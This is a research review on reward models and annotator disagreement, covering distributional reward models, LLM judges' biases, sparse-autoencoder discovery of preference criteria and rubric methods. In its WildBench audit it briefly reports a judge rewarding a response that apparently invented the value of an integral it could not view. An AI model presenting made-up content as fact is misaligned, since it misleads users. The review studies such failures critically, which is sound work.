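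One regression model, trained on combined ratings, scored two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points apart when most of them called a tie. On diverging pairs, the average gap was 1.22. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging pairs much like agreed ones. That conclusion is a little strong for this model, since 1.22 is about halfway between its gaps for agreed winners and agreed ties. But when annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap was larger, at 1.34, even though these are the pairs on which a developer would most want a small gap.

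Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry models less confident on all types of pairs. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average predicted probability for the response the model scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On agreed ties, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

The researchers then tested whether a small gap predicts strong disagreement among annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen uncontested one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. All the models that give each response a single score fell between 0.40 and 0.49. Nemotron, a published reward model with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest result, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

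A small gap between reward scores is a poor sign of disagreement because it can also mean that two responses are equally good. If the test included pairs that annotators agreed were ties, a detector based on small gaps would flag those first. Pairs that divide annotators may also have large gaps because the responses differ in an obvious way, as when one refuses a request and the other complies. A reward model trained to score compliance higher on average will score them far apart, even if annotators split evenly.

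### LLM judges on the same pairs

LLM judges have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the grading instructions from the benchmark Arena-Hard, which allow ties, and counted how often it named a winner:

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

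On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when annotators diverged as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often on diverging pairs, though not on those with significant preferences on both sides. Naming a winner on a diverging pair can be reasonable, because a pair counts as diverging even if three annotators prefer A and one prefers B. A clear verdict is harder to justify when strong preferences are evenly split.

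The judge also favoured certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, it chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Between two refusals, it usually chose one that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77 percent to 12) and rejected one that plainly stated it couldn't comply (22 percent to 71). A developer's model would therefore lose points for refusing briefly, even though many annotators may prefer that policy.

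On underspecified prompts, responses that answered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. This comparison is less informative because the two groups came from different models and may have differed in quality.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. The mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve of scores, and predicts

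P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The loss for each vote is −log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

Zhang and colleagues modified the mean-and-variance model to account for how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. They treat the difference between the two scores as normally distributed, with variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. Someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, so they include a correlation ρ, which they estimate from how often annotators called a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and 1.5 or more a significant one.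 Training adjusts the model until the share it predicts for each answer is close to the share of annotators who gave it.

The stronger labels help because they separate cases that look the same in forced choices. If the two means are equal, the model predicts:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 24% | 7% |
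| 3 | 13% | 13% | 31% |

Both rows would produce a 50–50 forced choice, but only the second describes a pair that provokes strong reactions. To find such pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a weight tuned on separate data. A low value means the spread is large relative to the gap.

Their five-class model is simpler and needs ratings like those in HelpSteer2. It predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and measures divisiveness as P(1) × P(5). A response that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 gets 0.25, the maximum. The measure misses milder splits, since a response that half rate 2 and half rate 4 gets 0.

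| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang's loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

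Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model and Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2023 version both detect strong disagreement better than chance, and on HelpSteer2 the 2023 version is almost as good at it. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts individual preferences as well as an ordinary reward model, while the 2023 version is much less accurate. The way Zhang and colleagues trained the 2023 version may partly explain this. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own experiments, it predicted helpfulness preferences with 68.4 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for standard training.

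The best AUROC, 0.648, is modest. Suppose the detector's scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of uncontested pairs would catch only about 23 percent of contested ones. In HelpSteer2, 15 percent of pairs have significant preferences on both sides, so fewer than three in ten flagged pairs would be contested. The test sets probably contained only about 55 to 75 such pairs each, which gives every AUROC a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The distributional models' advantage over single scores is probably real, but small differences among these models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

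### An audit of WildBench

Zhang and colleagues used the five-class model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge grades answers to real users' requests. They ran it on responses from the five highest-rated language models, averaged the divisiveness scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5 percent of the benchmark.

On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied while others refused, and the judge favoured the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. On six of these, one model asked for clarification, and it lost on five. The researchers recommend removing prompts like these from general benchmarks, so that a model doesn't lose points for a consistent policy that some people prefer.

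This shows that the detector can find questionable benchmark items, but not how well it finds them. The researchers didn't compare the 50 prompts with a random sample, and they had no annotator votes to confirm that people would disagree.

Disagreement with the judge can also reflect the judge's mistakes rather than differences in taste. One prompt linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value. The judge gave an 8 to a response that claimed to read the integral from the picture and a 3 to one that said it couldn't view images. If the first model couldn't open the link either, the judge rewarded it for making up the integral. Dropping the prompt would hide that mistake, but instructing the judge to reward honesty about missing information might fix it.

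### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

To find out whether distributional models can detect a known hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained them on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained some on one objective and others on both, without telling the models which objective had produced each label. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain:

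r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

An r² near 1 means the response largely determines its score, and a lower value means more of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's values were lower (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) but in the same order.

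The test shows that r² responds to a second criterion, but under conditions that made the criterion unusually easy to detect. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a model could predict the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel half the data with the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 and the original annotator judged by the same objective, they agreed 63 percent of the time. The categorical and mean-and-variance models also give such different r² values for the same data that r² is useful only for comparing datasets with the same kind of model. A developer who measures an r² of 0.53 on a new dataset can't tell whether its annotators applied two criteria or applied one carelessly.

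The researchers also used the spread to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25.1 percent of 187 pairs. The researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1 percent of their predicted scores instead of the average. This penalises responses that are helpful but harmful, because they score high on one objective and low on the other. With this ranking, the categorical model preferred the harmful response in 13.4 percent of pairs, down from 32.1 percent, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent.

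The same rule can hurt a minority. In the Pell Grant example, response B has an average utility of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.9, compared with 0.6 and 0.49 for A. The 1st percentile of a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is about −7.4 for B and −0.5 for A. A cautious developer would therefore choose A, which leaves the grant out, even with perfect knowledge of both means and variances. Caution makes sense when low scores mean harm, but here they mean only that most users didn't need the information.

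### Newer methods

Later work has tried to make the predicted variances more meaningful. Fang and colleagues prove that a mean-and-variance model trained only on binary choices or vote shares can't determine the size of its variances, because votes depend only on the ratio of a quality gap to the noise.

The proposed remedy is to add two rough labels per response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84 percent of judgements put a response above 0 and 16 percent put it above 2, its mean quality is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4.

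For models trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2 percent to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from LLM judges, because most preference datasets don't include such labels. In the theory, anchor labels vary with people's judgements, but each response in the experiments got a single machine-made score, which contains no direct information about how much people differ. The gains may so come mainly from the stronger models' ratings. On a second benchmark, PPE, one anchored version scored 58.2 percent, slightly below the 59.3 percent of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

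Halpern and colleagues train a small group of reward models instead of a single model that gives a spread of scores. They want the share of models that prefer a response to match the share of annotators who do. If annotators split 60–40, three out of five models would ideally prefer the majority's choice. They train the first model on the vote shares, the next on the errors that remain, and so on. They also prove that a small group can be accurate on average. This is because if k models each exactly copied the preferences of a randomly sampled annotator, the expected squared error in the vote share would be at most 1/(4k), or about 0.03 with eight annotators.

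In tests on four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always picks one winner. Such a model is easy to beat on datasets with as much disagreement as MultiPref, where the majority's average share is 63 percent. When the majority's share p is below 0.75, always predicting a 50–50 split has a smaller squared error, (p − 0.5)², than always picking the majority's choice, (1 − p)². A harder test would compare the groups with the probabilities from a single Bradley–Terry model, which can also predict a 60–40 split.

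*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the most flexible recent approach. Its reward model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score that fits the prompt and response, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Repeating this gives a sample of scores that can form several clusters, so the model can represent two camps of annotators, which a single bell curve can't.

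On HelpSteer2 responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most 1 point, the model predicted separate clusters 37.6 percent of the time. This rose to 55.5 percent when the ratings differed by 2 or more, and to 63.2 percent when a response had both low and high ratings. Separate clusters are therefore more common when people disagree, but they also often appear when people largely agree. As a yes-or-no test for telling responses with both low and high ratings from those whose ratings differed by at most 1 point, the model's predictions would have an AUROC of about 0.63. This figure isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' results, because it concerns ratings of single responses instead of choices between two, but it suggests that a more flexible model hasn't made detection reliable.

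### What a predicted spread leaves out

A distributional model might predict a wide spread of scores for the long answer about the wine stain. Annotators could disagree because some value its explanation of hot water, because some dislike its length, or because half of them never reached the advice on silk. Each of these would produce the same variance, as would annotators who are inconsistent in their own judgements. Saravanan and colleagues detect that inconsistency by using repeated judgements, which a more elaborate model output can't replace.

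The models also lose information about who disagreed. Suppose the long answer about wine and a long answer about bicycle repair both have wide spreads. If the same annotators liked both, they may share a criterion, such as valuing explanations that help with the next problem. If different annotators liked each, a shared criterion is less likely. A model that learns a separate spread for each response, without annotators' identities, can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues' groups of reward models don't recover the identities either, because infinitely many combinations of annotators could produce the same vote shares.

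Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spreads to work out what the model is missing. Zhang and colleagues did this with WildBench. They used the reward model to find 50 prompts, but recognised for themselves that the disagreement was about whether to refuse in some cases and whether to ask a question first in others.

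## How can an unstated criterion be found and named?

Zhang and colleagues could read 50 prompts themselves, but 200,000 comparisons are too many to read, and readers tend to notice the causes they already have names for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. The method first identifies how the two responses in a pair typically differ, without using the votes, and then tests which differences predict the votes, so nobody has to suggest a criterion in advance.

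### From two texts to 32 differences

The first step is to turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the responses differ, but a reader can't interpret any single one of them.

Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable parts:

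e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here e is a response's embedding, each d is a direction that the network learns once for the whole dataset, and each z measures how far this pair differs along that direction. Training makes the two sides as close as possible while allowing only about four of the 32 z's per pair to be nonzero. Because of this limit, each direction, called a "feature", has to capture a difference that recurs as a unit, such as a list in one response and paragraphs in the other. For the wine-stain pair, with the long answer as A, the z for "explains why a step works" might be 2 and the z for "gives a terse reply" might be −1.5, while those for jokes and emojis would be 0.

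The next step is to name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature has a large value and writes a short description of what distinguishes the responses. For each of 300 other pairs, a smaller model picks the response that better fits the description. If these choices correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain, the researchers keep the description. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test.

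The test is not very demanding. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the feature. The average correlation for all features, including those that failed, was 0.33. A name such as "emphasizes actionable steps" is therefore a rough label, and Movva and colleagues advise reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on it.

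Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in word count)

A positive β means annotators tend to choose the response with more of the property. The length term is there because some properties, such as an explanation, also make answers longer. With that term included, β shows whether annotators favour an explanation beyond what the extra words would predict.

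The resulting criteria include some that few developers would have thought to write down. In Community Alignment, annotators favoured actionable steps over advice about mindset, and disliked recommendations of luxury or off-the-beaten-path options. In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured direct advice over clarifying questions.

Each regression contains only one feature and the length difference, so a feature's apparent effect can include the effect of another that tends to accompany it. If responses with lists also give more concrete advice, some of the apparent effect of lists will be due to the advice. This seems to be a limited problem for the strongest features. When the researchers put the top ten from each of five datasets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 still predicted votes.

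### Do the features explain the votes?

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model they trained on the same votes and with a regression on the full embeddings. The table gives each method's AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won. The last column is the features' gain over chance (0.5) divided by the reward model's gain over chance.

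| Dataset | Features | Embeddings | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

LMArena is a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and the Reddit data use upvotes on people's comments. The average share is 67 percent, which is impressive for about four features per pair, but the share varies widely. On HH-RLHF, most of the shortfall arises in the embeddings, before the autoencoder simplifies anything. Later steps can't find a property that the embeddings don't capture. The researchers expected the embeddings to miss factual correctness, so they removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding problems. The method therefore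 largely can't detect accuracy, the most obvious criterion.

They also checked the features against Community Alignment's written explanations, which the method never uses. For 5,000 choices, a language model judged whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4 percent of explanations, compared with 33.3 percent when it was given four randomly chosen inactive features instead.

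The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features cover things annotators think about. It is weaker evidence that the features have the right effect, because the judge ignored direction. For example, it would match an annotator who praised a list to a feature described as "paragraphs, not lists". Since Wu's annotators readily justified choices they hadn't made, a match also can't show that the property decided the vote.

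### From an average to a spread

A criterion that divides annotators evenly can have an average effect of zero. If half of them like jokes and the other half dislike them equally strongly, β for jokes is 0, and jokes look irrelevant. To find out what people disagree about, Movva and colleagues give each annotator a separate slope:

P(annotator a prefers A) = σ(α + βₐz + γ × difference in word count)

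They assume that the slopes βₐ follow a bell curve and call a feature subjective when the curve is wide. Slopes estimated from a limited number of votes would vary even if everyone had the same taste, so they subtract that sampling error. For example, if the estimated slopes had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical standard error of 0.27, the real spread would be √(0.5² − 0.27²), or about 0.42.

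Another way to separate stable tastes from noise, besides asking annotators to judge the same pair twice, is to check whether they favor the same property across different pairs. Someone who chooses paragraphs over lists in many conversations has shown a consistent taste, even if she never sees the same pair again. The pattern also makes it possible to name the property she prefers, which a repeated vote on a single pair does not.

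The five features with the largest spreads in Community Alignment are:

| Feature | Mean slope | Spread | Implied share with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
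| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

The last column follows from the bell curve. For a feature that most people dislike, the share who like it is the area of a standard bell curve below mean / spread. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Since 18 percent of a standard bell curve lies below −0.915 and the spread is 0.42, the mean slope should be −0.915 × 0.42, or about −0.38. The paper lists −0.37, which gives 19 percent, so the numbers agree to within rounding.

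For an annotator with the average slope, −0.37, a one-standard-deviation shift towards paragraphs multiplies the odds of choosing a response by 0.69. An annotator one spread above the average has a slope of 0.05 and almost no preference. At two spreads above, the slope is 0.47 and the same shift multiplies the odds by 1.6. These slopes show the direction and size of the disagreement over format in Zhang and colleagues' datasets, and in Community Alignment they also show which annotators are on each side.

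The 18 percent depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, though. If 56 percent of annotators didn't care about format and the other 44 percent all had a slope of −0.85, the mean would still be −0.37 and the spread 0.42, but nobody would prefer paragraphs. Counting the annotators whose own slopes are clearly positive would settle the matter.

Carelessness can also produce a spread. Someone who clicks at random has a slope of zero on every feature, so a mix of careful and careless annotators will appear to disagree about the features the careful ones feel strongly about. The results fit this explanation worryingly well, since the five features with the largest spreads all have mean slopes of at least 0.25 in absolute value, while the five with the smallest spreads have mean slopes of 0.07 or less.

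But carelessness can't easily explain the result for paragraphs. It should shrink all of a person's slopes in proportion, yet practical suggestions have a slightly stronger average effect than paragraphs and only about half the spread. Even if carelessness caused the whole spread for practical suggestions, it would produce a spread of only about 0.21 for paragraphs, leaving about 0.36 unexplained. The effect of paragraphs also differs significantly by age, education and gender. I think real differences in taste best explain the spread for this feature, but I'm less certain about the other four.

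The ranking of features by spread is fairly reproducible. When the researchers divided the annotators into two random halves and estimated the spreads separately, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

### The same property, opposite votes

Preferences can also reverse from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark 12 general properties in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, and estimated the effect of each property on the votes. A flippant joke made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, the property PRISM annotators disliked most. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment annotators disliked them. HH-RLHF annotators wanted the model to refuse violent or illegal requests, but LMArena users disliked refusals more than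 any other property.

Developers often merge datasets like these before training. Suppose jokes raise the log-odds of winning by 0.3 in one dataset and lower them by 0.3 in another of the same size. A reward model that can't tell the datasets apart will learn a weight of about zero, the same as if annotators were indifferent to jokes. If the first dataset is three times as large, the weight will be about 0.15, and users who share the second group's preferences will get jokes they don't want. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing variable "hidden context", and here it is the source of the data. This is one of the easier kinds to deal with, because developers know which dataset each pair came from.

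A reversal can occur even if the two groups have the same tastes. Reddit users voted on other people's comments in a public forum, while PRISM annotators talked to a chatbot about subjects such as abortion and religion. The same person might enjoy a joke in the first setting and dislike it in the second. Both judgments would then follow from one criterion, that the tone should suit the occasion.

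Comparing different judges on the same pairs avoids this problem. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the method to 27,734 pairs judged by both people and three LLMs. All three LLMs favoured responses about concrete structures and measurable processes over those that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people slightly preferred the latter. On Reddit posts asking for legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes only about 30 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance, so the model and the voters must have been applying opposing criteria. One criterion was whether a comment pointed to outside resources. Reddit users rated such comments highly, and GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them.

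### Properties that never vary

Votes can reveal preferences only about properties that differ between the responses in a pair. Movva and colleagues call these preferences a dataset's measurable preferences, and they can vary greatly between datasets even when the annotators' task is the same. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write several deliberately different responses, which differed more in content, such as whether to recommend luxury or budget options.

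*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that ordinary sampling can miss values that people hold. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values, and compared their choices with the default responses of 21 language models. The models' English responses matched the values of only 41 percent of people. When a model wrote four independent responses to a question, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

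However, the instruction to write four answers with different values may have created a false criterion, because a model following it will sometimes force a value into a question that didn't call for it. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower than responses that didn't. Annotators were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability often had nothing to do with the question. When a beginner asked for help building a website, one response began with the environmental impact of websites. Another user asked for formal outfit ideas and got a suggestion to rent or buy second-hand.

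The criterion behind most of these votes is probably relevance, and "dislikes sustainability" is the wrong name for it. A reward model could still learn to dislike sustainability and penalise a good answer about solar panels. Relevance may not fully explain the effect, which differed significantly with annotators' politics and country. Prompts on which sustainability clearly matters would help to separate relevance from attitudes to the subject. If the dislike disappears on those prompts, it was about relevance, and any remaining difference between political groups is about the subject itself.

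### Is "uses lists" a criterion?

One Community Alignment annotator chose a response about a cycling route because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". This annotator's criterion is readability, and the list is the feature that provides it. Someone else might like lists because they seem thorough, and a third person might like how they look, but all three would have the same slope for the list feature.

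The distinction matters when the developer trains a model. A model that has learned to use lists will put a message of condolence into bullet points, while one that has learned to make answers easy to follow will use a list for the cycling route and a paragraph for the condolences.

The method tends to pick up a sign of the criterion rather than the criterion itself because it uses the responses without the prompt. It turns a rule such as "use a list when there are steps to follow" into an average preference for lists. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt made little difference to predictions overall, but on HH-RLHF, letting the effect of a response depend on its prompt raised the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.674. Developers could estimate an annotator's slope for lists separately for instructions, stories and personal advice. If she prefers lists only for instructions, readability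 is the better name for her criterion. They could also show her the same content as a list and as short, well-ordered paragraphs. If she no longer prefers the list, her criterion was not bullet points themselves.

The number of criteria found also depends on how many features the method is set to produce, so no list from it is a complete inventory of what people care about. In Community Alignment, the researchers found 24 distinct, well-described features when the method produced 32, and 72 when it produced 128. The larger set was more repetitive and didn't predict votes better on average, but a property that hardly affects the average may still divide annotators.

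### Asking a language model for principles

A more direct approach is to show a language model the votes and ask what explains them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this by reversing constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses according to a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgements and looks for the principles.

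A language model reads each pair of responses and the annotator's choice, then proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar rules and keep one from each group. The model then applies every remaining rule to the other pairs, and the researchers count how often each rule picks the annotator's choice, picks the other response or doesn't apply. They rank the rules by the number of correct choices minus incorrect ones, and the top rules become the constitution.

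The counting is essential because a language model asked to explain a vote will give a reason even if the vote was a misclick. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering, the constitutions did no better than chance on datasets whose preferences conflicted with the model's own.

The most informative test used such a dataset. The researchers reversed all the human choices they took from the AlpacaEval benchmark, so that a judge couldn't succeed by relying on its own preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66 percent with one derived from 65 other pairs.

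Like an average slope, the method can miss a criterion that divides annotators. A rule that half of them follow and half oppose will predict about half of their choices correctly, so the filter will discard it. A developer has to run the method separately on each person or group to find what divides them. Findeis and colleagues did this for two groups in PRISM, one that ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high and one that ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The first group's constitutions favoured concise responses, and the second group's often favoured more detail.

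This evidence is weak because the first group's data was 30 pairs that Mistral-7b had won. Any trait that sets Mistral-7b apart, including brevity, would predict those choices whether or not the annotators cared about it. There were also no held-out pairs to test the constitutions on. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that annotators used the principles.

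Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking ten features from each on five datasets. They found that 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena and tended to produce broad rules, such as answering "with specifics". But it did at least as well on one safety dataset, and many of its features still predicted votes when the researchers combined both sets of features. I would use both methods, since broad rules are easier to put into instructions and narrow features are easier to test.

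### Splitting a reward model into components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for criteria in the mathematics of the reward model. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, they also subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a small reward model.

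Some components matched recognisable qualities. On pairs that tested for humour, the best of the first 100 components picked the right response 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. But the word "humour" came from the benchmark, and Luo and colleagues found the component by checking all 100 against the benchmark's answers. The same component also did best on user-friendliness, so it can't be measuring either quality alone. Combinations of random directions, adjusted with five examples, reached about 91 percent on humour. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine the thousands of components by hand to learn what each one meant.

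Sparse features are much easier to name than principal components. In the study of LLM judges, Wedgwood and colleagues could describe 18 of 32 features from a sparse autoencoder, but only 4 of 32 principal components. Training a network on the judges' votes before extracting the features raised the AUROC from 0.61–0.66 to 0.81–0.84, but at most 6 of those features had a usable description, so the features that predict best are currently mostly ones nobody can describe. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe the features.

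A related group of methods, including *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), learns a few base reward functions from many people's choices and gives each person their own weights:

score for person u = w₁(u)R₁ + w₂(u)R₂ + …

It is tempting to read each R as a criterion and each w as how much the person cares about it. However, if R₁ is brevity and R₂ is warmth, a model could just as well learn "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", because

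w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(R₁ + R₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(R₁ − R₂)

Both versions give everyone the same scores, so when the weights can take any value, we can't tell from the votes which one has the real criteria. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret only a person's overall direction, which they split into a part that everybody shares and a personal part. Naming a direction is still hard. They built reference directions for concepts from example texts, but when a different language model wrote the examples, the new direction for "repetition" was about 104 degrees from the old one (a perfect match would be 0).

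They also found a bug in the code behind *LoRe*. The code stored each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around the text, so a model could identify it by its punctuation. Fixing the bug cut accuracy on held-out pairs from about 98 percent to 59 percent. Reading a few of the pairs that drove the predictions would have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to name features even when prediction is the only goal.

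Their main result challenges the idea that annotators have stable, individual criteria. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and on PRISM the personal part didn't reliably help either. The method could find strong personal differences. For artificial annotators with planted tastes, an annotator's own direction was about 40 points more accurate than another annotator's.

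This is compatible with the spread in slopes for paragraphs and lists. That feature is active in 16 percent of Community Alignment's pairs, and an estimated 18 percent of annotators go against the majority on it. Multiplying the two gives about 3 percent of choices, so even perfect knowledge of who likes paragraphs would hardly change overall accuracy. When Movva and colleagues personalised this one feature, the AUROC on held-out conversations rose by at most 1.1 percent. Together, the two studies suggest that annotators differ over format, but that this accounts for only a small part of their disagreement. Eldagla and colleagues point out that their method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent differently. The rest of the disagreement could come from such preferences or from noise.

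## Does writing new criteria from disagreements improve evaluation or training?

A developer who has identified a criterion behind a disagreement can add it to the annotators' instructions or to a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or an LLM judge uses to grade responses. More complete rubrics seem to help in training. But in the most direct test of rewriting contested criteria, LLM judges agreed more with each other afterward and no more with people than before.

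### Criteria that appear during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professional developers try to write down what they wanted from a language model. Most worked on a task that had the model pick out named entities, such as people and companies, in 100 tweets. The developers used a tool in which GPT-4 suggested criteria and wrote several automatic checks for each. Meanwhile, they graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their grades.

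The developers worked out many of their grading criteria only by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

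Some criteria are unstated because nobody has formed them yet. Longer instructions can't solve this, since the person writing them hasn't seen the output that would bring the criterion to mind. Drift also means that one person's early and late labels can follow different criteria, even if the labels look consistent. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades.

The study also shows that two people can state the same criterion and mean different things by it. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag symbol and therefore suited only the second.

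With nine people and sessions of about an hour, the study can show that drift happens but not how common it is. It also can't show that the later criteria were better. Relaxing "all" to "most" might reflect a better understanding of the task, or the participants might have lowered their standards to what the model could manage.

### Adding criteria while the model trains

If people discover criteria by looking at outputs, a rubric written before training will miss some, because training keeps producing new kinds of output. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds a useful point, that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, gets the same full marks as one that adds an irrelevant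 fact about solubility in acid.

Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt and extends it during training:

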